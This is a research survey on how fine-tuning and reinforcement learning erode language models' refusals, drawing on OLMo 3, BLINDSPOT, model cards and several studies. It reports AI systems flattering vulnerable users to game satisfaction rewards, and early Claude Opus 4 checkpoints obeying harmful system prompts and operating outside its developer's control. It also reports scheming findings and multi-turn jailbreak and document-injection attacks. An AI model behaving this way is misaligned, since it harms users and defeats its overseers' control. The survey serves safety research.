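Some of the other measures in the study changed far more. Li and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 statements of social stereotypes, and agreement rose from less than 40% to more than 80%, mostly during the imitation stage. They suspect that the helpfulness data made the models more inclined to agree with users. Leakage of private information during conversations rose by 12%. They had expected helpfulness and trustworthiness to conflict directly on this measure.

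The models seemed to improve on a test of moral judgement, in which they were shown descriptions of immoral actions and asked whether each action was against human morality. The share of wrong "no" answers fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. However, the correct answer was always "yes", so a model could also improve its score by saying "yes" more often. This would also raise its agreement with stereotypes, so a general shift towards "yes" could account for some of the gain in moral judgement and some of the rise in bias.

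### The stages of a current open model

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tracks how harmful compliance changes across training stages in twelve 7-billion-parameter checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Two branches start from the same base model. The Instruct branch produces an ordinary assistant, and the Think branch produces one that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Both go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO and then reinforcement learning (RL). Five other checkpoints, called "RL-Zero", come from applying RL directly to the base model, each with a different training objective.

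The researchers used 436 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, two public safety benchmarks. They sampled one response to each prompt and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the final answer was unsafe.

| Checkpoint | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
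| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% |

Both branches were much safer after SFT than the base model. Some of that difference may come from the prompt format, which was plain completion for the base model and chat for the later checkpoints.

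The unsafe rate then rose at the DPO stage in both branches and on both benchmarks. RL lowered it in three of the four cases. On SORRY-Bench, the Think branch ended slightly below its rate after SFT, and RL reversed more than half of the Instruct branch's rise. On AILuminate, RL reversed about two thirds of the Think branch's rise, but the Instruct branch's unsafe rate rose slightly further.

Some of these changes may be noise. Latif and colleagues ran the Instruct checkpoint from the SFT stage twice with the same settings and got unsafe rates of 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, and 4.8% and 5.4% on AILuminate. The Instruct branch's rise from 8.9% to 9.8% under RL is not much larger than the differences between those two runs. Its rise on SORRY-Bench at the DPO stage is only about ten prompts, from 13 to 23.

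The DPO rise is more convincing because it appears in all four comparisons and under a second judge, SORRY-Bench's own, which applies a looser standard for what counts as fulfilling a request. Under that judge, DPO raised the compliance rate from 14.2% to 24.9% in the Instruct branch and from 34.9% to 46.3% in the Think branch. RL brought the Think branch back to 34.6% but left the Instruct branch almost unchanged at 24.1%.

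Measured in odds, the scale on which the reward gap acts, DPO had a larger effect on the Instruct branch than on the Think branch. According to the main judge, it multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by 1.8 on SORRY-Bench and 1.9 on AILuminate in the Instruct branch, compared with about 1.4 on both benchmarks in the Think branch. In percentage points, the effect was similar or larger in the Think branch, because the Instruct branch started with a lower unsafe rate.

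The study doesn't show what caused the rise, because each stage changed the training data and the objective together, and the two branches also differed in both. None of the checkpoints came from a helpful-only run measured repeatedly during training. A positive reward gap in the DPO comparisons would produce a rise like this one, but so could training on unrelated tasks that happened to weaken refusals. Since the OLMo 3 training recipe is open, researchers could test the first explanation by repeating the DPO stage with more comparisons in which a refusal is the preferred response.

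The RL-Zero results show that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models more harmful. All five models started from the same base model, but their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% to 55.7%. The objective and the data seem to matter far more than the use of reinforcement learning itself, although the study doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

### Why the results disagree

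The training prompts may explain much of why Anthropic's and OpenAI's results differ. Anthropic's helpful-only policy sampled answers to red-team prompts during training, so a positive reward gap could change those answers directly. OpenAI's policy wasn't trained on harmful requests, so its answers to them could change only as a side effect of other training. Politeness might carry over to harmful requests, and so might a habit of doing whatever the user asks. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't cover requests outside the training prompts, so it doesn't predict which effect would be stronger.

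The reward gaps also seem to have differed. Anthropic's helpfulness reward model gave higher scores to the more harmful versions of answers, while OpenAI's did not distinguish refusals from disallowed content. Even if OpenAI had added harmful requests to the training prompts and kept the same reward model, compliance might not have risen much, at least under light optimisation.

It is not clear why two reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons differ in this way. Size alone probably does not explain the difference, because the Anthropic data produced a preference for harmful answers both in a 52-billion-parameter reward model and in Tanwar and Atanasova's models of fewer than 2 billion parameters. The content of the comparisons, or the instructions given to the people who made them, is a more likely cause.

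The starting model matters less for the direction of the drift than for how quickly it appears and what the measurements capture. In the log-odds equation, a positive gap raises compliance from any starting rate between 0% and 100%. If training starts from a pretrained model, an increase in competence can be mistaken for an increase in willingness to comply. Starting from a model that already follows instructions, as OpenAI did, reduces that problem. The OLMo 3 checkpoints after SFT are the closest to what a developer would release, since they already refuse most harmful requests, but the training that followed did not use a helpful-only reward.

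Differences in measurement can explain why toxicity stayed flat in the study by Li and colleagues, but they are less likely to explain the conflict between Anthropic's and OpenAI's results. Polite, accurate instructions for a crime would get a high score on Anthropic's scale and count as disallowed content on OpenAI's. The two tests could still disagree if they contained different proportions of requests for hate speech and for criminal advice, because politeness would reduce measured harm more for hate speech.

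A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train policies against a single helpful-only reward, starting some runs from a pretrained model and others from a model that already refuses, with and without red-team prompts. They would measure the reward gap on the starting models' own responses. At each checkpoint, they would record separately how often the policy tried to comply and how useful its answers were. If attempted compliance rose only in the runs with red-team prompts, training on harmful requests would be the likely cause. If it also rose in the other runs, compliance would be spreading from ordinary requests to harmful ones.

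## Loss of refusals when training contains no harmful requests

A model can come to refuse fewer harmful requests while training only on harmless tasks, as some small models did while learning arithmetic. But OpenAI's helpful-only policy became safer even though PPO never sampled an answer to a harmful request.

A reward gap on harmful requests can't directly cause either change. The objective averages reward and KL distance over the prompts in the training mix, so a prompt outside the mix adds nothing to either term. If a policy stored its answers in a lookup table with a separate entry for each prompt, training on arithmetic would not change its answers to harmful requests.

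But a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that improves its arithmetic also slightly shifts its response to a request for a fraudulent bank message. For a small update, calculus gives the size of the shift:

change in log-odds of compliance ≈ sum over all weights of (change in the weight) × (effect of that weight on the log-odds)

The formula does not determine the sign of the sum. The sum is positive if the arithmetic update moves the weights towards compliance, negative if it moves them towards refusal, and near zero if the two skills are largely unrelated.

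When GRPO trains directly on harmful requests, compliance rises slowly at first if the model almost always refuses. Change that spreads from arithmetic training avoids this slow start, because the strength of the updates doesn't depend on how often the model refuses harmful requests. Firm refusals still offer some protection, since compliance follows the same S-shaped curve in either case, but compliance can rise without the policy ever sampling a harmful answer during training.

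### A general habit of answering

The spread could happen in at least two ways. Training on harmless prompts might strengthen a general tendency to answer, or it might overwrite the features that recognise harmful requests and trigger refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists more specific explanations from earlier research. Safety training may change only the first few tokens of a response, or only a sparse set of weights, so that small updates can undo it. A fine-tuned model may also return towards its pretrained behaviour, an effect known as "elasticity", because pretraining used far more data.

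Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, tested whether models learn compliance as a general habit, using supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. They reworded harmless questions so that a safety-trained model tended to refuse them, then trained the model to give the original harmless answers. They trained other copies on the original questions. A judge model then rated answers to 520 harmful prompts from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). Three small open models averaged 1.00 to 1.13 after training on the original questions, and 2.08 to 2.82 after training on the reworded ones. Training on openly harmful answers gave averages of 4.59 to 4.74.

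The more refusals the training had to undo, the more harmful the model became. Wang and colleagues built four datasets with identical answers, in which the model at first refused 6%, 18%, 49% or 88% of the questions. Its harmfulness scores after training were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, with one run for each dataset.

But unlearning refusals on harmless questions did not always weaken them on harmful ones. In two other datasets, the model at first refused more than 90% of the questions. One dataset let the model fit the answers by learning to ignore a predictable feature of the prompts, and after that training it answered only 5% of harmful prompts without a refusal phrase. The other dataset offered no such shortcut, and the model trained on it answered 69%. In a 3-billion-parameter model that the team followed for 300 steps, compliance with harmful requests rose early, then fell most of the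 way back with one kind of shortcut but only part of the way without one.

A helpfulness reward could create the same conditions. When a safety-trained model refuses harmless requests, a good reward model scores answering above refusing. The policy then learns to answer requests that it used to refuse, and it might start to answer harmful ones too. This is conjecture, because supervised training supplies the answer to a question, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy learns nothing from a question that it refuses in every sample.

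The evidence that training overwrites the features behind refusal is weaker. Wang and colleagues compared the weight changes from training on the reworded questions with those from training on two openly harmful datasets. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Among the 5% of weights where the reworded questions had the most distinctive effect, the similarities were 0.13 and 0.23, compared with 0.04 and 0.20 for ordinary questions. The similarities were higher for the reworded questions, as expected, but the differences are small and don't show what the changed weights do.

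### Arithmetic and the last stage of pretraining

Reinforcement learning on arithmetic is a cleaner test of whether refusals can disappear as a side effect, because the reward involves no judgement of helpfulness. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model pretrained on 49 billion tokens. They continued pretraining several copies on 500 million more tokens each, about 1% of the original amount. They trained one copy on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All the copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals.

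After this stage, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful prompts and the safety copy 88.2%, averaged over three benchmarks. Lu and colleagues then used GRPO to train both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and a KL penalty held each copy near its starting point. Both copies went from almost no correct answers to about 59% correct. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1. When the task was Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the refusal rates fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points.

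Training on common divisors multiplied the web copy's odds of not refusing by about 3.2 and the safety copy's by about 1.6. Before GRPO, the safety copy refused slightly less often than the web copy, so a developer comparing the two at that point would have had no reason to prefer it. The KL penalty did not prevent the loss of refusals, and could not have done so directly, because it applied only to arithmetic prompts.

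Lu and colleagues could not identify the mechanism. They looked for it in a related experiment, in which DPO on general helpfulness comparisons lowered refusal by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. DPO changed the weights of both copies by almost exactly the same amount, so the size of the change does not explain why the safety copy lost fewer refusals. Familiarity with refusal phrases doesn't seem to explain it either, because another copy had been trained on text about how AI should behave, with more explicit refusal language than the safety text, and gained no consistent protection.

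The safety text also had to come last. When filtered web text followed it, the benefit disappeared. Models may revert towards their most recent pretraining, which would explain why the order matters, but nobody tested this explanation directly.

The losses may be much smaller in a fully pretrained model. Lu and colleagues repeated the DPO experiment with an OLMo 2 checkpoint trained on about 4 trillion tokens. The web version still refused about 85% of harmful prompts afterwards, so it lost at most about 15 points. The advantage of the safety text shrank to about half a point, perhaps because 500 million tokens were a tiny fraction of the pretraining data.

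A model that stops refusing harmful requests does not always comply with them in a harmful way. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and a separate classifier agreed with the count on 97–99% of responses. But the classifier's ratings of how harmful the responses were showed at most a weak difference between the two copies. A model with 1 billion parameters may stop refusing and give a useless answer instead. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so part of what the safety text preserved was over-refusal.

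### Refusals that hold in conversation but not in search

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found a loss of refusals in search agents. An ordinary refusal test would have missed it. They trained Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions with a search tool, using PPO or GRPO with a reward for correct final answers in the right format. The questions were harmless, and the models had already learned to refuse harmful requests.

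When a user asked directly for something harmful, the trained models refused about as much as the originals. A judge model gave the two versions of Qwen refusal scores of 92.5 and 91.8 out of 100. But when the researchers prompted the models to search first, the original models tended to turn the request into a safer query, for example about the legal consequences of a crime, while the trained models often issued several harmful queries in a row. The safety score of their searches was up to 69.6% lower. The trained Llama model also issued many harmful queries without this prompting, although it still refused in its replies.

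Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward. Queries that closely match a question often retrieve its answer, so training reinforces them, and the models also came to write queries that closely matched harmful requests. Over 200 training steps, question-answering accuracy rose while the safety of prompted searches fell.

The team also found a direction in the models' internal activity that controls how safe their search queries are. Pushing the original Qwen model towards the safe end raised its search safety score from 36.1 to 64.5. During reinforcement learning, the models drifted towards the harmful end, reaching about 2.5 times the original models' position. In Qwen, this direction was almost unrelated to the one that controls refusal, which suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened a habit of searching and left the refusal features largely intact. Safety training had not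 taught the models which searches to avoid, only how to reply to harmful requests.

### Reinforcement learning that seemed to preserve safety

*Verifiable-reward training* is reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether the model's answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained this way, and two given supervised training on worked solutions, with the models they started from. Over five sets of harmful prompts, the share of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after verifiable-reward training and rose by almost 25 points after supervised training.

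The average combines results from very different starting models. The table shows the share of harmful responses on BeaverTails, the largest of the five sets at 1,000 prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RL on mathematics, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RL on mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RL on mathematics, GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% |
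| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on mathematics, GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code, GRPO | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on mathematics, GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

Among the models trained by reinforcement learning, the share fell only in the two that started from the mathematics base model, which rarely refused to begin with. It rose in the other four, though three of those rises could be noise. The fourth, in the 32-billion-parameter model, was nearly four standard errors, but it did not clearly appear in the other four prompt sets, which had between 40 and 178 prompts each. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning does much less damage than supervised training on reasoning examples, but weaker evidence that it does no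 damage to a model that already refuses reliably.

Cho and colleagues also prove that safety stays the same if a response's success and its safety are statistically independent. This is the zero-covariance case of Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem. A mathematics checker would give every response to a harmful request a reward of zero, so success and safety would be independent and the reference policy would be optimal on that request. But the argument requires the request to be in the training mix, where the KL penalty can keep the policy from changing.

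In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give a more general reason to expect less damage from reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised examples or GRPO without a KL penalty. For the same performance on the new task, GRPO preserved more of the model's older abilities.

They found that the KL divergence between the original and trained models predicts forgetting, even when it is measured only on prompts from the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. KL divergence depends on the order in which the two models are compared, and they used the opposite order from the training penalty. The penalty's order did almost as well in the classifier, explaining 93% of the variation.

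They argue that reinforcement learning moves the model less than supervised training does because the policy learns from its own samples. Many policies can solve a task, and a policy trained on its own samples tends to reach a nearby one, whereas supervised training pulls it towards whatever answers the examples contain. Two comparisons support this explanation. A method that learned only from the policy's correct samples behaved much like GRPO, so the penalty on wrong answers was not what protected the older abilities. In the image classifier, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

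Shenfeld and colleagues tested knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and code, but not refusals. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports a similar advantage for reinforcement learning in safety training, where it preserved reasoning ability better than supervised training did. That result also concerns a capability, and refusals may be easier to lose than capabilities if they depend on only the first few tokens of a response.

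### What could reconcile the results

The choice between supervised training and reinforcement learning explains much of the disagreement, but not why the web copy in the arithmetic experiment lost 17 points under GRPO. One possible reason is that this model had a lot to learn. If it started with 1% of answers correct, reaching 59% required a KL distance of at least 2.0 nats on the arithmetic prompts, whereas improving from 50% to 70% requires only 0.08 nats. If the pattern in *RL's Razor* extends to refusals, a model should lose more of them when it learns a new skill than when it improves one it already has.

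Distance on the new task can't be the whole explanation. The web and safety copies learned arithmetic equally well but lost very different numbers of refusals. In the DPO experiment, the safety copy's KL divergence was about 10% lower by a rough estimate, but it lost about 25% fewer refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues mainly compared training methods applied to the same starting model, so their results don't rule out large differences between starting models. The Qwen models that Cho and colleagues studied were larger than Lu's and had far more pretraining, which may have made their refusals harder to remove. A base model that seldom refuses has few refusals to lose, and the OLMo 3 base model's unsafe rate changed little under reinforcement learning on mathematics.

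What researchers measured also matters. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Under a neutral system prompt, an automated toxicity score averaged 17.7% for the original models, 31.4% for models trained with GRPO-style reinforcement learning and 41.9% for models trained on supervised examples. Reinforcement learning again did less damage than supervised training, but it still did some. These are only toxicity scores, though, and the study's largest fall in safety, from 80% to 20%, was in models that imitated a stronger model's reasoning.

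Kini and colleagues also measured KL divergence on the prompts where they tested behaviour, and larger divergences often accompanied larger declines. Part of that relationship is automatic, since a model's behaviour on a prompt can't change without some divergence there. The measure is therefore useful for detecting a change, but not for predicting one from harmless training data.

Finally, Cho and colleagues tested how models responded to harmful prompts, but not how they acted with tools. Their results and those of Yang and colleagues could both hold for the same model if it kept refusing in conversation but had learned to search before it refused.

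### Why the remedy is different

If a reward favours compliance, the developer can correct it. When refusals disappear during arithmetic training, however, the reward may have no flaw to correct, since correct answers should be rewarded. Adding a term that rewards refusals of harmful requests would have no effect unless the training mix also included such requests.

Yang and colleagues found a remedy for search agents that needs only harmless training questions. They subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model's internal activity at the start of a search moved towards the harmful end of the direction they had found. This restored search safety to roughly the original models' level, with little loss of accuracy and 0.3% more computation per step. A penalty on a random direction had no such effect, which is evidence that movement in the harmful direction contributed to the problem.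 They tested the remedy with the same kinds of prompts that had revealed the problem, so it may not work against prompts designed to get round it.

A developer can also train refusals to withstand later updates before reinforcement learning begins, as Lu's safety text did to some extent.

Another option is to add harmful requests to the training data and give every response to them the same reward. The KL penalty would then apply to those requests without a reward gap to counter it. In the formula for the optimal policy, any KL coefficient above zero preserves the reference policy's refusals, whereas the earlier example needed a coefficient of about 1.4 to counter a one-point gap. In practice, the effect of training on other prompts might still outweigh a very weak penalty, and none of these studies tested the idea. The rewards on the added requests must also be equal. If the developer scored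 them with a helpful-only reward model, the policy would be rewarded directly for compliance that it had previously learned only as a side effect.

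## Why early checkpoints can look safe, and regressions that developers found late

A model can pass every refusal test partway through training and still end up complying with harmful requests. Training may not yet have sampled a compliant answer to reinforce, or the tests may omit situations where the model already complies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published an account of a model that behaved worse than they wanted, but none of the accounts isolates the cause.

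### How rarely a refusing model samples compliance

When GRPO trains directly on harmful prompts, it can reinforce only the compliant answers that the policy produces. If the policy complies with a prompt at rate p, a group of eight responses contains at least one compliant answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8.

| Compliance rate | Chance of a compliant answer among 8 | Average number of groups needed to get one | Chance that a 500-prompt test finds none |
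|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 125 | 61% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 13 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 57% | 1.8 | practically 0% |

The last column assumes one response to each test prompt and the same compliance rate on all of them.

At a compliance rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of the groups carry no information about the choice between complying and refusing, so the next checkpoint will probably look much like the last. But a training run draws far more samples than a test does. The helpful-only run in *Constitutional AI* used about 674,000 red-team prompts. A policy with that compliance rate, answering each prompt once, would produce about 670 compliant answers. That could be enough to start the S-shaped rise in compliance, although a 500-prompt test would more likely than not have found no compliant answers.

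GRPO also gives a rare answer a lot of weight when it appears, because it divides by the spread of rewards in the group. If all compliant answers earn one reward and all refusals earn a lower one, a lone compliant answer in a group of eight scores about +2.6 and each of the seven refusals scores about −0.4. In an evenly split group, the scores are +1 and −1.

A test that finds no compliant answers is weak evidence of how much more optimisation it would take for compliance to rise. If the true rate were 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%, a 500-prompt test would find no compliant answers 61%, 95% or 99.5% of the time. Yet by the log-odds equation, with the same reward gap, a model with the lowest of these rates would need only two thirds more optimisation strength than one with the highest to reach 50% compliance. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 responses,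 none of them compliant. Tracking the average KL distance wouldn't help predict the rise either, because harmful prompts barely affect it.

Real refusals also differ in reward, so a group of eight refusals can still change the policy. If the reward model gives higher scores to refusals that include part of what the user asked for, training will make those more common, and later samples may include more of it. Compliance could rise gradually this way even if the policy almost never gave a full answer at the start. A test that sorts responses into refusals and compliant answers would miss the beginning of this change, but a graded harmfulness score might detect it.

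### Safety training as a filter on what the policy tries

Earlier safety training makes harmful answers rare, so reinforcement learning finds fewer of them to reinforce. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested how well this protection holds by using GRPO to train 11 open chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated settings.

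The reward was a language model's prediction, from 1 to 10, of how satisfied the user would be. Half of the users, whom the researchers call "gameable", wanted something that an honest adviser wouldn't give them, such as encouragement to start smoking. The reward ignored harm to these users, though it roughly matched good advice for the rest. Encouraging a bad decision differs somewhat from complying with a harmful request, since many gameable users ask for advice that the assistant should give. But the training pressure is similar, because pleasing the user can earn a higher reward than protecting them.

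In Therapy Talk, the model plays a therapist and sees notes that describe the gameable users as easily influenced. In Action Advice, it is a general chatbot and has to infer from the tone of a message that the user wants validation. In Political QA, gameable users want agreement with their ideology. A different language model scored the responses for harmful encouragement or political agreement. The main measure was the largest difference between the scores for gameable users and other users at any point in training.

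In Therapy Talk, larger models ended up less harmful, with a rank correlation between size and harm of −0.84 (on a scale from −1 to 1). In the other two settings, larger models ended up more harmful, with correlations of +0.81 in Action Advice and +0.72 in Political QA. The Political QA result is fragile, because leaving out a single model could reduce the correlation to 0.12.

To see whether the protection in Therapy Talk came from size or from safety training, Eshuijs and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter base models in the same way as the chat models. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, whereas chat models of the same size as the base models showed little or no harm. This supports the filter idea but doesn't prove that safety training alone is responsible, because chat models have also learned to follow instructions, including the instruction to act as a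 therapist.

The researchers then changed Action Advice step by step until it resembled Therapy Talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between model size and harm. The correlation came close to the strongly negative correlation in Therapy Talk only after they also explicitly described the users' vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but are also better at noticing from a user's tone that flattery will be rewarded. Safety training that protects a model in one setting may therefore fail in another, even with the same training method and a similar reward.

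In Therapy Talk, the Qwen1.5 chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no difference between the two kinds of user. The 4-billion-parameter model's harm score did not increase during the first half of training, but then rose sharply and ended above those of the two smallest models. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that its safety training limited exploitation at first, and that its greater ability made the exploitation more effective once the safety training stopped working. A developer who stopped testing halfway through would have grouped it with the two larger models.

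Tests on the starting models gave little warning. The researchers drew 100 samples from each model before training and found no significant correlation between the harm gap and model size in any setting. In Action Advice, larger models if anything had smaller gaps before training, but they had larger gaps afterwards. These comparisons are indirect, because they relate a model's starting gap to its size and benchmark scores rather than to its final gap. The researchers also found that, within a model family, more capable starting models usually assigned lower probabilities to harmful responses, even in the settings where those models did worse after training.

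Existing safety benchmarks also mostly failed to predict later harm. A combined score for resistance to three kinds of jailbreak had correlations with harm ranging from −0.09 to +0.21. A sycophancy benchmark predicted harm much better in Action Advice, where models that scored as less sycophantic became less harmful (a correlation of −0.87), but its correlation in Therapy Talk was weak and not significant.

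Eshuijs and colleagues argue that the filter is stronger under GRPO than in an earlier study by Williams and colleagues, which used KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation). That study collected one response to each of 160 prompts, then trained on the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring responses. A harmful answer that appeared only once would enter the training set if it scored well. GRPO compares a few responses to the same prompt, so in their view it can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces consistently.

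The researchers didn't run KTO, so this contrast is inferred from the design of the two methods. Any single response has the same chance of being harmful under either one. If that chance is 1%, a batch of 160 responses has an 80% chance of containing at least one harmful response, and so do 32 GRPO groups of five. The number of samples may therefore matter as much as the algorithm. The researchers' runs were short, with 600 prompts and 3,000 responses. Half of those responses went to gameable users, so a model that encouraged harm 0.1% of the time would be expected to do so only once or twice in the run. Some of the larger models that stayed safe might have become harmful in a run a hundred times as long.

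A model could also earn a high reward without giving harmful responses. Among responses to gameable users in Therapy Talk, the harm score explained only 5% of the variation in reward, compared with 29% in Action Advice and 65% in Political QA. Asking the user questions raised the reward in both advice settings. Caution, refusals and suggestions to see a professional lowered it, so training could make a model less careful well before the model encouraged anything harmful.

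### What a first refusal leaves out

Most refusal tests send one harmful request and judge one reply. A model can pass these tests and still comply when the user persists, when the request comes through a tool, or when an instruction at the start of the conversation has changed its role. The search agents in the previous section passed ordinary refusal tests but still issued harmful queries.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured how long refusals last. Its benchmark places a model in a simulated workplace with files, messages, permissions and tools. Another language model plays a user who adapts to each reply, perhaps by claiming that a manager has already approved the request. The benchmark has 35 scenarios and 22 families of attack, some of which hide instructions in documents that the model retrieves. Conversations average 14.7 turns. An unsafe completion is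 one in which the model carries out or enables an action that the scenario's rules prohibit. The judgement is based on both what the model wrote and what happened in the simulated system.

The table gives results for five of the 13 models. The first and last columns of figures are percentages of all adversarial conversations. The middle column is the percentage of initial refusals that were later followed by an unsafe completion.

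| Model | Refused at first | Refusals that later failed | Unsafe completions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 16% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 27% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 34% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36% | 47% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20% | 60% | 58% |

Models that refused more often at first were also more likely to maintain their refusals. Even so, a test that checks only whether a model refuses at first would miss a larger share of these models' failures. GPT-4o refused at first but later complied in 15% of conversations, which accounted for roughly two thirds of its unsafe completions. Mistral Large 3 did so in 12% of conversations, about a fifth of its unsafe completions.

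These shares are approximate because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. For four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of conversations that turned unsafe after a refusal is one or two percentage points higher than the share that turned unsafe at all, which is impossible if both describe the same conversations. All four models have low failure rates. Asif and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

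GPT-4o's rate of unsafe completions also rose with the length of the conversation, from 5% when conversations were limited to one turn to 11% at four turns, 17% at eight and 22% at full length. When the user couldn't see the model's replies, the rate was 11% rather than 22%, so the larger number of attempts alone doesn't explain the increase with length.

Repeating the same test also uncovered new failures. GPT-4o failed in 23% of the combinations of scenario and attack when each was run once, and failed at least once in 51% when each was run ten times. If every combination had been equally risky, ten runs would have produced a failure in about 93% of them. The failures were therefore concentrated in certain combinations, and a developer who ran few tests could easily have picked only the safe ones.

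Judges who saw only the final response missed 22% of the unsafe completions. For example, a model might share a confidential file and then write a cautious closing message.

BLINDSPOT shows that how often a model refuses at first can differ widely from how often it keeps refusing under pressure. The rate of first refusals could therefore stay flat across checkpoints while refusals under pressure steadily decline. BLINDSPOT compares only finished models, though, so it can't show which kind of refusal disappears earlier in training.

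### Harmful system prompts in early versions of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own training. According to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, early checkpoints of Opus 4 often followed harmful *system prompts* (instructions that a company building on a model places before the user's first message). When a prompt cast the model as a shopping assistant for illegal online markets, it placed simulated orders for fentanyl and stolen identities and searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Given other prompts, it offered advice on terrorist attacks against infrastructure.

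A more targeted test used system prompts for applications that would deceive and harm their users, such as a medical app selling sham treatments. The early checkpoints almost always complied. The released model returned to the much lower compliance rate of earlier Claude models.

While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. The company restored the data but didn't think the omission was the only cause, and fixing the problem took several changes to its fine-tuning methods. Anthropic doesn't report the effect of each change separately, so it's unclear how much of the problem came from the missing data. It also doesn't name the other causes. One could be a reward that favoured obedience to the system prompt, but the published evidence neither supports this nor rules it out.

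The early checkpoints in this case were the unsafe ones, and later training made the model safer, so the case doesn't show drift towards harm over a training run either. It is relevant because refusal in one setting didn't carry over to another. Anthropic describes the harmful system prompts as completely overriding the model's normal strong aversion to harmful uses, so the early checkpoints presumably refused similar requests without them. The card's results for direct requests can't be compared directly with the early checkpoints' behaviour, because they come from the released model, which gave a harmless response 98.4% of the time.

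Claude Opus 4 had a related problem. If a scenario told it that it had already copied itself off Anthropic's servers, it would generally keep operating outside the company's control. Anthropic regards this as another form of excessive deference to instructions. The company found that ordinary training had barely penalised the behaviour, and it added specific countermeasures only very late in training, so the released model still largely behaved this way. Anthropic did not consider this an immediate threat, because the model rarely began an attempt to copy itself out and the company trusted its security to stop one.

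An early checkpoint can also look worse than the model that users receive. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found so much scheming and deception in an early checkpoint that it advised against deploying it. Anthropic believes that deference to harmful system prompts explained most of this behaviour and that the released model was roughly in line with its other models, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on the released model.

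### More violations in Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash is closer to the pattern that a helpfulness reward would produce, because it followed instructions better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, but also broke more safety rules. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares the two models on automated tests. The April 2025 preview of 2.5 Flash had a violation rate 4.1 percentage points higher for text responses and 9.6 points higher for responses to images. Its score for following instructions while remaining safe was 30.1 points higher.

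In the version that Google later released for general use, the increases in violations were larger, at 8.7 points for text and 12.9 for images, and so was the gain in instruction following, at 33.5 points. Two versions of a model are far too few to show that one change caused the other.

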